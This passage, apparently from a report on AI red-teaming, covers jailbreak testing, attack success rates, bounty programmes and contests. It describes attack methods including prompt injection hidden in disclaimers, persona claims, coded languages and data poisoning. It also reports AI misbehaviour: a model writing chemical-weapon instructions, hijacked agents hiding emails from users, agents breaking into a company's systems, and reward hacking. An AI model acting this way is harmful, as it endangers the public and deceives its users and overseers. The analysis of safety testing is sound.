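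Finding out what the model refuses takes longer, because a refusal in a chat window may not carry over to other settings. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* reports on pilot tests in which Anthropic had the model operate a graphical interface. Besides writing the mustard gas instructions, Claude managed a criminal gang's accounts in a spreadsheet. Anthropic rarely or never saw such behaviour in text-only conversations, and it concluded that its standard training was probably less effective in graphical interfaces. This looks like mismatched generalisation in a recent model, whose training to refuse in conversation didn't fully carry over to spreadsheet work. A tester therefore has to check again what the model refuses with each tool the agent can use.

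Results are also harder to interpret when the target is an agent. An agent may take twenty steps before it does anything forbidden, and the tester has to go back through the log to find where it went wrong. Without the log, the tester may have only the final result to learn from. To start a clean session, the tester has to open a new chat and restore the files, messages and web pages to their original state, because something left over from the last attempt may affect the next one.

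In indirect prompt injection, the tester may not talk to the model. Melo found that an attacker could disguise malicious code by putting carefully worded text in a legal disclaimer, where an AI tool analysing the code would read it. In attacks like this, the tester can't persuade the model over several messages and can only wait for the result and start again.

Some tests go on long after the session ends. Melo's checklist of around 15 issues includes data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from. Some bots are trained further on their users' conversations, so he may keep telling a bot that the moon landing was fake and check later whether it repeats the claim when he asks about it directly. He also sets up a website containing information that appears nowhere else, then looks for that information in the bot's answers.

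Testers who rely on habits formed on chatbots can leave large gaps in this kind of testing. Anthropic's graphical tests gave similar results on Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder, the weakness had persisted from one model to the next unnoticed.

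## How a finding is judged and what the developer does with it

When a tester reports a jailbreak, a reviewer decides whether it is real, how serious it is and whether the developer should act on it. The reviewer may work for the developer or, in a contest, for the organiser. They mainly check whether the output breaks a written policy and is accurate and detailed enough to matter, and whether the jailbreak is new, works repeatedly and works on other forbidden requests. Bounty programmes publish rubrics based on criteria like these.

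### What makes a finding serious

An output may be shocking without breaking any rule, so the reviewer needs a written policy to compare it with. According to Ahmad and colleagues, at OpenAI that policy could come from the company's usage policies, its moderation software or its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

Even with a policy, some cases are hard to decide. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of attack prompts. Two of them found it hard to say whether a model that supplied Ed Sheeran's lyrics had infringed copyright. Another struggled with prompts about smoking cannabis, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Some replies also begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer.

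A reply can break a policy and still be useless, as when a model answers a question about building a bomb with invented instructions that wouldn't work. Early jailbreak research often counted such replies as successes because the model hadn't refused. In 2024 Souly and colleagues published StrongREJECT, a benchmark meant to correct this. Its grader gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer on how specific and convincing it is. The team found that older grading methods greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, compared with human judgement, partly because jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make its answers worse. A model that has to reply in an odd code, for example, has more chances to make mistakes.

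StrongREJECT is now mainly of historical interest, but the problem it addressed remains. A convincing answer may also be wrong in a way that only a specialist would notice. One interviewee told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that professionals would have to judge whether an answer about poison gas was accurate. Ahmad and colleagues expect such judgments to become harder, because reviewers will need more knowledge to assess what better models produce.

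The AI Security Institute looks for universal jailbreaks that extract forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide it. A technique that gets past the refusals but makes the answers much less accurate would not meet this standard.

The reviewer then tries to reproduce the jailbreak from the tester's notes. A technique that works once in 50 attempts is still worth reporting, since an attacker can keep trying, but the developer needs to know how often it works. The reviewer also compares the report with earlier ones. A duplicate usually adds little, unless the developer thought it had fixed the flaw.

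Finally, the reviewer considers how widely the technique works. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the AI Security Institute, Xander Davies distinguishes a one-off toxic remark from a "recipe" that consistently produces harmful, accurate information. The reviewer may need to test the technique on other requests and in other languages. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues described how a model answered a question about whether long phone use would affect his eyesight. In English, it replied sarcastically that going blind now would spare him trouble later, while in Chinese it told him not to worry.

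A reviewer shouldn't simply add up the answers to these questions. If a technique would work on far more dangerous requests, it may deserve more attention than a detailed answer to one forbidden question, even if it has produced only a rude poem so far.

### What an attack success rate means

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a specified judge counts as producing a forbidden result. Two testers can report very different rates for the same model if they count differently. Suppose a tester makes ten forbidden requests ten times each, and the model answers five of the requests once each. The rate is 5% per attempt but 50% per request.

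The same test can make models look very unsafe or fairly safe, depending on the measure. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a London organisation, put 627 requests to 134 models. All but two of the models (98.5%) gave some information useful for an attack, but a user who claimed to be a terrorist got a usable reply in just under 2% of cases.

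A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and so a 98% chance of failure. If the attempts are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't affect the others, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The attacker therefore has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

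A test with no successes doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and they all fail. If the true rate were 1%, this would happen about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. At the usual 95% confidence level, the tester can rule out rates above roughly 1% but not lower ones. Statisticians use a shortcut called the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit at about 3 divided by the number of failed attempts. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success. Even a 1% rate would give an attacker about a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts.

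These calculations suit a program that sends the same prompt repeatedly in clean sessions, but not a human tester, who reads each refusal and changes the next attempt. In Tech Against Terrorism's test, a user who claimed to be a safety researcher got a usable reply 16.9% of the time, nearly nine times as often as the supposed terrorist. A tester who failed with one story would soon try another, so the chance of success could rise sharply from one attempt to the next.

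Adaptive attempts can also make a test look more thorough than it is. If a tester tries 300 small variations on one idea and the model refuses them all for the same reason, the tester has learned very little about any other idea, and the 1% limit would be far too optimistic.

An average rate can also hide differences between requests. A 2% rate over 100 different requests might mean that the model always answers two of them and never answers the other 98, however often they are repeated. A useful report therefore gives the number of attempts per request, the judge, and whether the attacker could learn from earlier attempts. Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-6 Astra in 8.5% of scenarios, which at least makes the number of attempts clear.

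### How long an expert needs

Developers and outside testers can also measure how long a skilled person takes to find a jailbreak. This suits human attacks better than a success rate, because the time includes the failed attempts that the tester learned from.

Most of the figures here come from the AI Security Institute. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's later test of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026. The table also includes Matt Fredrikson's rougher figures for Gray Swan's 2024 contest, which he gave Kahn from memory.

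| Source | Target | Time to a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn | Weakest chat models in Gray Swan's 2024 contest | Minutes |
| Kahn | Best-defended chat models in the same contest | Many hours, usually within about a day |
| AI Security Institute | Earlier of two systems released six months apart in 2024–2025, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| AI Security Institute | Later of the two systems, biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
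| Davies | One model, biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| Davies | The same model, other harms | About 10 minutes |
| The Decoder | GPT-5.5, cyber misuse | 6 hours |

The times do not form a simple trend. GPT-5.5 took slightly less time to break than a system released at least several months earlier, but the attacks concerned different kinds of harm. The AI Security Institute suggests that misuse may be easier to block in areas with few harmless uses. Cybersecurity has many, so six hours there may reflect as much defensive work as seven hours in biology. Davies also reports that his team took between about 30 minutes and 5 hours to break models from different developers. The claim that models now take hours to break is therefore true only of some models and some harms.

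Fredrikson's account is even harder to compare with the others, because he was recalling the contest two years later and because a day of hundreds of people attacking the same models may represent far more work than a day spent by one expert. It does support the institute's finding that models took longer to break when their developers had invested more in safeguards. In his account, the models broken within minutes were often open-source ones from Chinese developers, while those from OpenAI and Anthropic lasted longest.

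Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking and which techniques they already know, and it measures the time needed to discover a jailbreak, not to use it. If an expert spends seven hours devising a technique and then publishes it, others may be able to copy it in minutes. The AI Security Institute expects that novices would need far longer than its experts to devise a similar attack, but they might not need that long if they had access to a published one.

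Attackers also improve, so a model that took seven hours to break when it was new might take less time a year later. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates effort in dollars rather than hours, which makes automated attacks easier to compare, but these estimates can also become outdated because the price of an attack can fall.

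### From a finding to a repeatable test

Once the reviewer accepts a finding, the developer has to decide what the model should have done. Sometimes this is obvious, as when testers of the image generator DALL-E 2 got around its ban on sexually explicit pictures with "visual synonyms", harmless terms for things that look like the forbidden content. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before it released the system.

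Because an attacker could reword a blocked prompt, developers use the original to generate many similar ones. Ahmad and colleagues explain that for DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like those from its testers. A language model turned each prompt into a request for the image generator. OpenAI then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether that language model had refused the forbidden prompts or rewritten them enough to comply with the policy.

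OpenAI could then rerun the test whenever it changed the system, without hiring people to attack it again. Ahmad and colleagues say that red-teaming with outside experts takes a lot of time and money, so a developer gets more value from a campaign that produces reusable tests.

Some findings lead the developer to test more than whether a model refuses. When testers noticed that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in formats such as Base64, OpenAI began to study whether one model could encode a message for another to read. Testers of GPT-4o, which can speak, recorded a wide range of voices and accents. OpenAI used the recordings to check whether the model performed well and refused when it should for different speakers.

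A developer can also use a finding to train classifiers. Anthropic, for example, rewrites sample requests in the style of known jailbreaks, so each new jailbreak provides another style to use. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company improved the safeguards around GPT-5.6 to cover universal jailbreaks that its automated red-teaming had found. It also added classifiers that look for signs of cyber abuse in the model's internal activity.

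The developer then retests the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes regression testing, which means rerunning old tests to check that a fault hasn't returned. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is a large improvement, but it means less if the test prompts closely resembled the training data. A model that has learned to refuse a particular prompt will probably refuse it again, which reveals little about how it would respond to a new attack. Developers can reduce this problem by reserving some of the variations for testing only. They can also have outsiders continue to attack the safeguards. While working on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI described the AI Security Institute's testing of its biological safeguards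 as an ongoing collaboration rather than a check before one launch.

### Why a fix can block too much or too little

A fix teaches a model or classifier to recognise a group of requests. If the group is too broad, the fix also blocks harmless requests that resemble the jailbreak, as happened to programmers using Claude Fable 5. If it is too narrow, a slightly different attack still works.

Needless refusals are especially hard to avoid because real attacks are rare. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of jailbreak attempts and wrongly blocks only 0.5% of harmless requests. If it receives a million requests and 100 are jailbreak attempts, it will block 99 of those attempts and about 5,000 harmless requests, so about 98% of the requests it blocks will be harmless. Users whose harmless requests are blocked may rephrase them, switch to a competitor or complain, which gives the developer a reason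 to relax the classifier.

To limit this problem, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company considers potentially high-risk. This is better than making the model stricter for everyone, but it depends on identifying the right users. OpenAI may miss a careful attacker with a new account, or flag a security researcher who has a legitimate reason to ask about malware.

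Close variants of a jailbreak still work when the fix relies on a detail the attacker can change. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that the models in its test responded to the stated purpose of a request rather than the request itself. Its founder, Adam Hadley, said that a model which refuses a terrorist but answers a supposed researcher "has not been made safe. It has been made polite." He has a point, although a stated purpose sometimes affects whether a request is acceptable. The model usually can't check whether that purpose is real.

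As Wei and colleagues warned, a classifier also can't block a request that it can't interpret. The AI Security Institute gives the example of an attacker who talks to the model in a language or code that the classifier doesn't understand. Adding more examples in plain English would not close that gap. The institute has also found that coverage is uneven within a single category of misuse, and that models answer some forbidden requests without any jailbreak.

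Fixes have the least effect on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. People who already have a copy can keep using the old version, remove the trained refusals and switch off any classifiers. Tech Against Terrorism tested 13 models with their refusals removed, and all of them failed. Developers of open-weight models need to find serious problems before release, because they can't take a model back afterwards.

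### How researchers make and reuse attack data

Developers publish little about how they build their test sets, but Alvarado Garcia and colleagues describe in detail how other people build theirs. They searched public collections for red-teaming datasets and invited 76 people who had worked with the datasets. The 22 who agreed to talk all had a background in computer science. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry. The study is therefore better evidence about academic research than about practice at OpenAI or Anthropic, though developers and academics may use some of the same public datasets.

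Twenty of the participants thought of red-teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts. They judged their work mainly by attack success rate, how much of this space they had covered and how different the successful prompts were from one another. The other two, who came from language processing, thought of it as detecting bad content, such as hate speech.

Twelve participants had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones. Those who reused a dataset often did so because earlier papers had used it, which made their results easier to compare. This is reasonable, but it also means adopting the original authors' decisions about what counts as harm. Participants rarely questioned those decisions, though one had removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a popular collection, because he disagreed with their labels.

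Large datasets could also contain less variety than their size suggested. One participant found that most of the harmful actions in a dataset called BeaverTails were rewordings of one another. Refusing many versions of the same request is weaker evidence of a model's safety than refusing the same number of different requests.

Some participants instead collected attacks from real conversations or contests. This gave them more realistic and inventive material, but far more than they could read. One had helped run a competition that produced more than two million interactions, too many for people to check. Only eight of the 22 participants reported using any human evaluation, even though most considered people more trustworthy than automated graders, whose scores could change when they graded the same prompt twice.

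The biggest gap was in attacks that unfold over longer conversations, which only three of the 22 participants studied. The other 19 concentrated on single prompts. A professional tester often needs many turns to get past a model's safeguards, so a high score on most of these datasets may be a poor guide to how the model would hold up against a professional. None of the participants had worked with experts outside computer science on red-teaming, which makes it harder to tell whether a dangerous-looking answer would work.

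Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend building tests around particular users and settings, bringing in experts on each kind of harm, and judging whole conversations. This would probably make the results more realistic but harder to compare between models. A developer's rules against misuse can also obstruct research. One participant said that OpenAI had banned his lab from using its models through software because the lab's safety research had triggered such rules.

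### Whether red-teaming is "security theater"

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed research papers and industry cases in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). They found that people used "red-teaming" for activities with different targets, consequences and purposes, and that the purposes were often vague. They argued that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk came close to security theater, a term for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

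The objection is strongest when a developer announces that it has red-teamed a model and gives few details. The announcement doesn't reveal whether the testers looked for the right harms, had enough time or found something that the developer chose to ignore. Ren and colleagues' interviews in China include an example of such theater, in which one tester's boss hinted that his team should let the defenders win.

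Ahmad and colleagues partly concede the point. Citing Feffer and colleagues, they write that red-teaming "on its own is not a panacea", and they recommend combining it with benchmarks, automated tests and outside assessments. But a method can be incomplete without being theater, and Feffer and colleagues accepted that companies might use red-teaming effectively in private.

The best reply to the charge that testing is theatre is that it has led to changes that made some models harder to break. Davies says his team reported attacks to OpenAI and Anthropic and worked with them on fixes. The AI Security Institute attributes recent progress in safeguards partly to developers' efforts to find universal jailbreaks and repair them quickly. It also credits better safety training and extra monitoring, so testing explains only part of the increase from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours in the time needed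 to break a model.

This reply works better for private testing than for public claims about it. After the AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, so the finding had consequences. However, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The public therefore learned that outside experts had found a serious weakness and that OpenAI had responded, but had no independent confirmation that the updates worked.

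## Bounties and prize competitions

Unlike salaried and hourly testers, bounty hunters and contestants get paid only when they succeed. Developers advertise as much as $50,000 for a single jailbreak, but in the four contests with the clearest published figures, the prize money came to less than $200 per entrant.

### From application to payment

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the company's bounty rules as they stood in March. Applicants fill in an online form, and Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive. HackerOne, which runs the programme, invites the people Anthropic accepts. They sign a non-disclosure agreement and open a Claude developer account using an email address from HackerOne.

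Anthropic then gives the bounty hunter free access to its most advanced public model, with the same classifiers that ordinary customers face. The hunter may use this access only for authorised red-teaming. Anthropic also supplies a list of harmful questions about biology, which it shares only with accepted participants. The hunter tries to find one technique that gets detailed answers across the list. A technique that works on only one question is unlikely to earn anything. A jailbreak that produces malware is also unlikely to earn anything, because the programme concentrates on biological threats.

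Participants can submit a report at any time. Anthropic scores the model's answers for detail and accuracy and pays on a sliding scale, up to $35,000 for each universal jailbreak. It keeps the scoring rubric private and has sole discretion over awards. The jailbreak must be new, so someone who spends weeks on a technique that another participant has already reported will probably get nothing.

A hunter who expects to spend 100 hours on an attempt would need about a one-in-seven chance of winning the full $35,000 to match a contractor's $50 an hour. An expert who has broken earlier versions of the classifiers might reasonably accept those odds, but most newcomers would do better with the hourly contract.

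The non-disclosure agreement lets participants say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without Anthropic's permission, they can't reveal a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. They also can't reveal the questions, the models they tested, details of the safeguards or the names of other participants. A successful hunter therefore can't show the work to a future employer, although Anthropic's job advert for a red-team engineer asks for published work. Anthropic may store, share and publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely.

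Anthropic raised its top award from $15,000 in 2024, when it first tried the idea, to $25,000 for a short round in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). That round used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to test classifiers that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic then moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological misuse that people had found on social media and other public sites, which could help it defend against techniques already in circulation.

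### What OpenAI will and won't pay for

OpenAI's equivalent also concerns biology. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to ten questions about biological and chemical safety with one universal prompt, starting from a clean chat. It offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. For GPT-5 that September, OpenAI (2025) offered the same sums but required that the prompt not trigger moderation.

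OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and kept the $25,000 prize. It requires a single prompt, which is stricter than Anthropic's request for a general technique. Many testers get past a model's safeguards gradually over a long conversation, and such an attack might not qualify.

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July. OpenAI did not explain the increase, but it may have expected jailbreaks to become harder to find or wanted more experts to apply. It promised to tell participants about later changes to the list of eligible models, so outsiders may not know whether the list now includes GPT-6 Astra.

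Applicants to the programme give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI can make smaller awards for partial success but doesn't promise any.

OpenAI also has a public Safety Bug Bounty, which excludes jailbreaks. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*, it covers hijacked agents if the harmful behaviour occurs in at least half of attempts. Other eligible findings include leaks of OpenAI's confidential information and ways to evade an account ban. Someone who only gets ChatGPT to write forbidden text must wait for a private campaign on that kind of harm and be accepted into it. OpenAI may be trying to avoid receiving too many reports of minor jailbreaks, since anyone with an account can attempt one and a specialist may have to judge the result.

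The $50,000 for a universal jailbreak is more than OpenAI's base payment for most critical flaws in conventional software, but well below the maximum. OpenAI increased its security bounties in November 2026, and a critical flaw in a core product can now earn a base payment of up to $30,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). The limit for an exceptional critical flaw is still $100,000, but bonuses can bring the total to $172,000.

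### Anthropic's two tests of its classifiers

Neither company's bounty rules include the number of people who have won. But Anthropic has published results from a private bounty and a public challenge, both earlier tests of the classifiers it now uses.

| | Private bounty, 2024 | Public challenge, 3–10 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Prototype classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Demonstration system on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, launched after Anthropic had improved the prototype |
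| Entry | By invitation | Open to anyone |
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| People counted | 183 who were active | 339 who passed at least one question |
| Estimated effort | More than 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Money offered | Up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak | $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak |
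| Result | No universal jailbreak | Four passed all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |

The private bounty required participants to get detailed answers to all ten questions with a single jailbreak, and nobody did. But the prototype used too much computing power to be practical as a product. It also refused too many harmless requests, and a filter can be very hard to get past if it is allowed to block many legitimate users.

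Anthropic then revised the system. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the new classifiers increased refusals by 0.38%, too little to distinguish from chance. They also raised computing costs by 23.7%. The company then opened a demonstration to the public.

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. If Anthropic had closed the challenge on the fifth day, it could have reported a second test with no complete success.

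The number of successes also depends on how success is defined. All four entrants obtained detailed answers to every question, but Anthropic accepted only one technique as universal, from the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova. It called Hunter Senft-Grupp's technique borderline, because he had to supply parts of one answer himself and make significant changes for some other questions. The other two, Valen Tagliabue and Andres Aldana, passed with methods that did not meet the contest's definition of universal and would not have counted under the private bounty's rule.

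An automatic grader made the public challenge easier than a real attack. It used Claude to check whether each answer shared enough detail with one from an internal model without safeguards. Contestants could quickly learn whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

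The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. It fixed the errors and regraded the work of two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth, and neither became a winner.

These results show that a crowd can find, within a week, a universal jailbreak in a system whose developer had good reason to think it robust. In total, 13,960 people took part in the public challenge and spent more than 10,000 hours on it. Anthropic's headline figure of 339 people leaves out thousands of others who tried the demonstration without passing a question. The results don't show that the revised classifiers were weaker than the prototype, because the public challenge had fewer questions, a narrower subject and a much larger crowd.

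### What the average entrant earned

Anthropic paid the four winning entrants a total of $55,000. That averages about $162 for each of the 339 people it counted, or about $15 for each of their 3,700 hours, which is less than half the lowest hourly rate in the contractor adverts. Including everyone who tried the demonstration lowers the average to about $4 a person and at most $5.50 an hour.

About 99% of the 339 participants got nothing, because only people who passed all eight questions could win a prize. Even the two who passed seven were not paid. Passing all eight did not guarantee payment either, since Anthropic had promised money only to the first person to do it and the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. It decided afterwards to pay the other two finishers as well, and if it paid the advertised prizes in full, those two shared $25,000.

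Many entrants may not have entered for the money. Anthropic announced the prizes on 5 February, two days after the challenge opened, so the earliest entrants started without any promise of payment. Like the hobbyists of 2022, some were probably curious or wanted to beat a difficult system. That makes the low average less troubling, but Anthropic still got a lot of skilled work cheaply. At $50 to $100 an hour, 3,700 hours of contract testing would have cost between $185,000 and $370,000.

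### Gray Swan's Arena

The security firm Gray Swan regularly runs contests like this. Its Arena opened in September 2024 with a contest to jailbreak chat models, which offered $40,000 and drew about 100,000 attempts.

The agent contest of spring 2025 had a larger prize fund, $171,800, with money from the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* shows how it divided the money:

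- $86,000 for the competitors who broke the most behaviours, either in a single round or overall
- $45,000 shared among competitors in proportion to their successful breaks
- $25,800 for being first to achieve every target behaviour in a round on a given model
- $10,000 for finding harmless requests that the agents wrongly refused
- $5,000 for the first 50 newcomers to succeed, at $100 each

This spread the money much more widely than Anthropic's challenge did, but many people still went unpaid because Gray Swan only paid competitors who had earned at least $100. In the company's example, each break would earn $5 from the shared fund, so someone with no other prize would need 20 breaks to reach the minimum. Smaller earnings carried over to future contests. The ten people with the most breaks could also get a faster route to a job interview at Gray Swan or the AI Security Institute.

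Competitors attacked anonymous models and immediately received a verdict from AI judges on whether each attack counted. They could appeal to human judges from the British and American government institutes. Competitors had to write their attacks without automated tools and keep them private until 30 days after the contest.

In a later Gray Swan contest on indirect prompt injection, attackers had to make the agent take the harmful action and also keep it out of its final reply to the user (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In one scenario, an agent checking someone's email had to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Software checked the agent's actions, and a model scored its reply. In three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded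 against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Contest | Prize money | Entrants | Average per entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, chat models, 2024 | $40,000 | 631 | $63 |
| Anthropic, classifiers, 2025 | $55,000 | 339 | $162 |
| Gray Swan, agents, 2025 | $171,800 | Nearly 2,000 | About $86 |
| Gray Swan, indirect prompt injection | $40,000 | 464 | $86 |

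The averages are only roughly comparable because Anthropic left out people who passed no questions. The $40,000 for the prompt-injection contest works out to less than $5 per successful attack.

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with its largest contest so far, "Indirect Prompt Injection Black". Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November. Kahn reports that a person must now operate each agent being tested. If someone ignores an agent that starts doing something it shouldn't, Gray Swan bars them from the current contest and later ones.

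The ban on automated tools was meant to keep the contest fair. The new rule seems aimed at keeping the agents under control, which is a reasonable concern after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Gray Swan runs the contest in simulated environments. Its staff and outside testers try to break out of them, and the company watches for signs that an agent has found an unknown software flaw and escaped.

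The public Arena, unlike some of the private ones, uses only models with safeguards. Gray Swan may invite the best public competitors to work for its clients, so a contest that pays little may still lead to better work.

### How HackAPrompt compares

HackAPrompt, the Arena's closest rival among public contests, says it has given away more than $100,000 in prizes and lists OpenAI among its sponsors. Gray Swan had paid out over $370,000 by June 2025. Both have claimed to be the largest of their kind. HackAPrompt describes itself as the largest AI red-teaming platform ever, while *Current State of AI Agent Security*, in its summary of Zou (2025), calls the Arena the world's largest public one.

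HackAPrompt has been more open with at least some of its data, publishing every submission from a track named after the jailbreaker Pliny. Gray Swan released only 95 successful attacks from the prompt-injection contest, all against a Qwen model, and none of them worked on the closed models. HackAPrompt's approach is more useful to researchers studying how people attack models, including failed attempts, but it also gives attackers more material. Gray Swan's caution makes more sense when the attacks still work on products in daily use.

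The two platforms also attract some of the same people. Valen Tagliabue, the first person to pass all eight questions in Anthropic's challenge, had earlier won HackAPrompt's first competition. According to HackAPrompt, he has a background in psychology.

### What prizes buy and what they distort

A contest lets a developer find people it would never have thought to hire. The lawyer who topped the original Arena is one example, and Tagliabue may be another. Much of the value comes from finding such people, because a few skilled participants have an outsized influence on the results, as Dziemian and colleagues found. Doubling the number of entrants may therefore achieve little unless it brings in more skilled people.

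Contests can also produce public evidence. CAISI, the US government centre that helped to analyse the prompt-injection contest, values such results as information about current models and as a way to improve later tests. The published results name each model, including those that did badly. They are not fully independent, because several of the developers sponsored the contest and employ some of the paper's authors. But a developer would find it harder to suppress a bad result in a joint publication with competitors and two governments than in a private report.

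The figures need careful interpretation, though, because contestants don't behave like a random sample of attackers. They choose which models and scenarios to attack and can reuse tricks that have worked elsewhere. Gray Swan reduced one source of bias by giving each participant different anonymous names for the models, so most models faced between 130 and 160 people. Contestants could also see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues say this makes their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single-turn attack, not an estimate of how often attacks happen in practice.

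Scoring rules shape what people look for. In the 2025 agent contest, a competitor earned credit only once for each behaviour on each model. After one success, they had no financial reason to learn how often the same attack worked, although a developer would want to know. Bonuses for being first and tie-breaks based on speed also discouraged careful study. Organisers can correct for such gaps by paying for work that competitors would otherwise neglect, as with the $10,000 for wrongful refusals.

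Other organisers have tried different rules. Microsoft gave more points for harder levels in its Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge, which discouraged teams from collecting points on easy levels. At the DEF CON convention, Gray Swan ran a small contest that rewarded the most interesting attacks instead of the fastest. This may encourage original work, but judges can disagree about what is interesting, and the most interesting attacks may not be the most dangerous.

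The large amount of unpaid work is harder to defend. Developers receive useful data from people who earn nothing, although contestants choose to enter and can learn a lot, enjoy themselves and gain a public record. Before the relaunch, the Arena's general terms gave Gray Swan and its partners an irrevocable licence to use every submission for any purpose, whether or not it won a prize. The company told entrants in the 2025 agent contest that it did not train its defences on their attacks. That statement may have applied only to that contest, since Gray Swan has used Arena attacks to train its commercial products.

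A fairer scheme would pay something for documented partial progress, such as seven questions out of eight. It would cost more and might attract weak reports from people hoping for a small payment. OpenAI's discretionary partial awards are a compromise, but entrants can't count on them when deciding whether to spend a month on the problem.

Bounties also produce less public evidence than contests do. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement for the GPT-5.5 bounty covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. There are good reasons not to publish a working jailbreak for biological misuse, but they don't apply to the number of people who tried, the hours they spent or the number of awards. If OpenAI has announced no winner, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards held or someone broke them and the agreement prevents them from saying so.

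## How human testers compare with automated red-teaming

Developers also look for jailbreaks with automated red-teaming programs. Skilled people beat the programs in two studies from 2024 and 2025, but the programs did better in a third. The balance may have shifted since then. OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes an attacking model that did far better than people at hijacking AI agents.

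### The automated loop

In most automated red-teaming, a model proposes an attack, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the score guides the next attempt. This loop runs until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. The judge may be a classifier, a general-purpose language model or, for an agent, ordinary code that checks whether a forbidden action happened.

The method goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), in which one language model wrote test questions for another and a classifier scored the answers. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts the attacking model so that high-scoring attacks become more likely. They looked for leaked data and contact details, among other things.

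Later programs differ mainly in how they use the score. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds. The first uses the target's internal numbers, which outsiders usually can't see, to choose small changes to the wording. The second keeps a pool of promising attempts and has a language model rewrite them. The third trains the attacker, as Perez and colleagues did. Nasr and colleagues treat human red-teaming as a version of the same loop, since a tester also makes an attempt, looks at the result and revises the best one.

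### How a faulty judge misleads a program

The loop improves whatever the judge measures, which may not be what the developer cares about. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attacker had to make a defended model print a particular phrase instead of doing its task. The attacker found that repeating a string many times made the model likely to echo it. This raised the score but was weak evidence about the defence, because language models tend to copy repeated text anyway. Researchers call this reward hacking.

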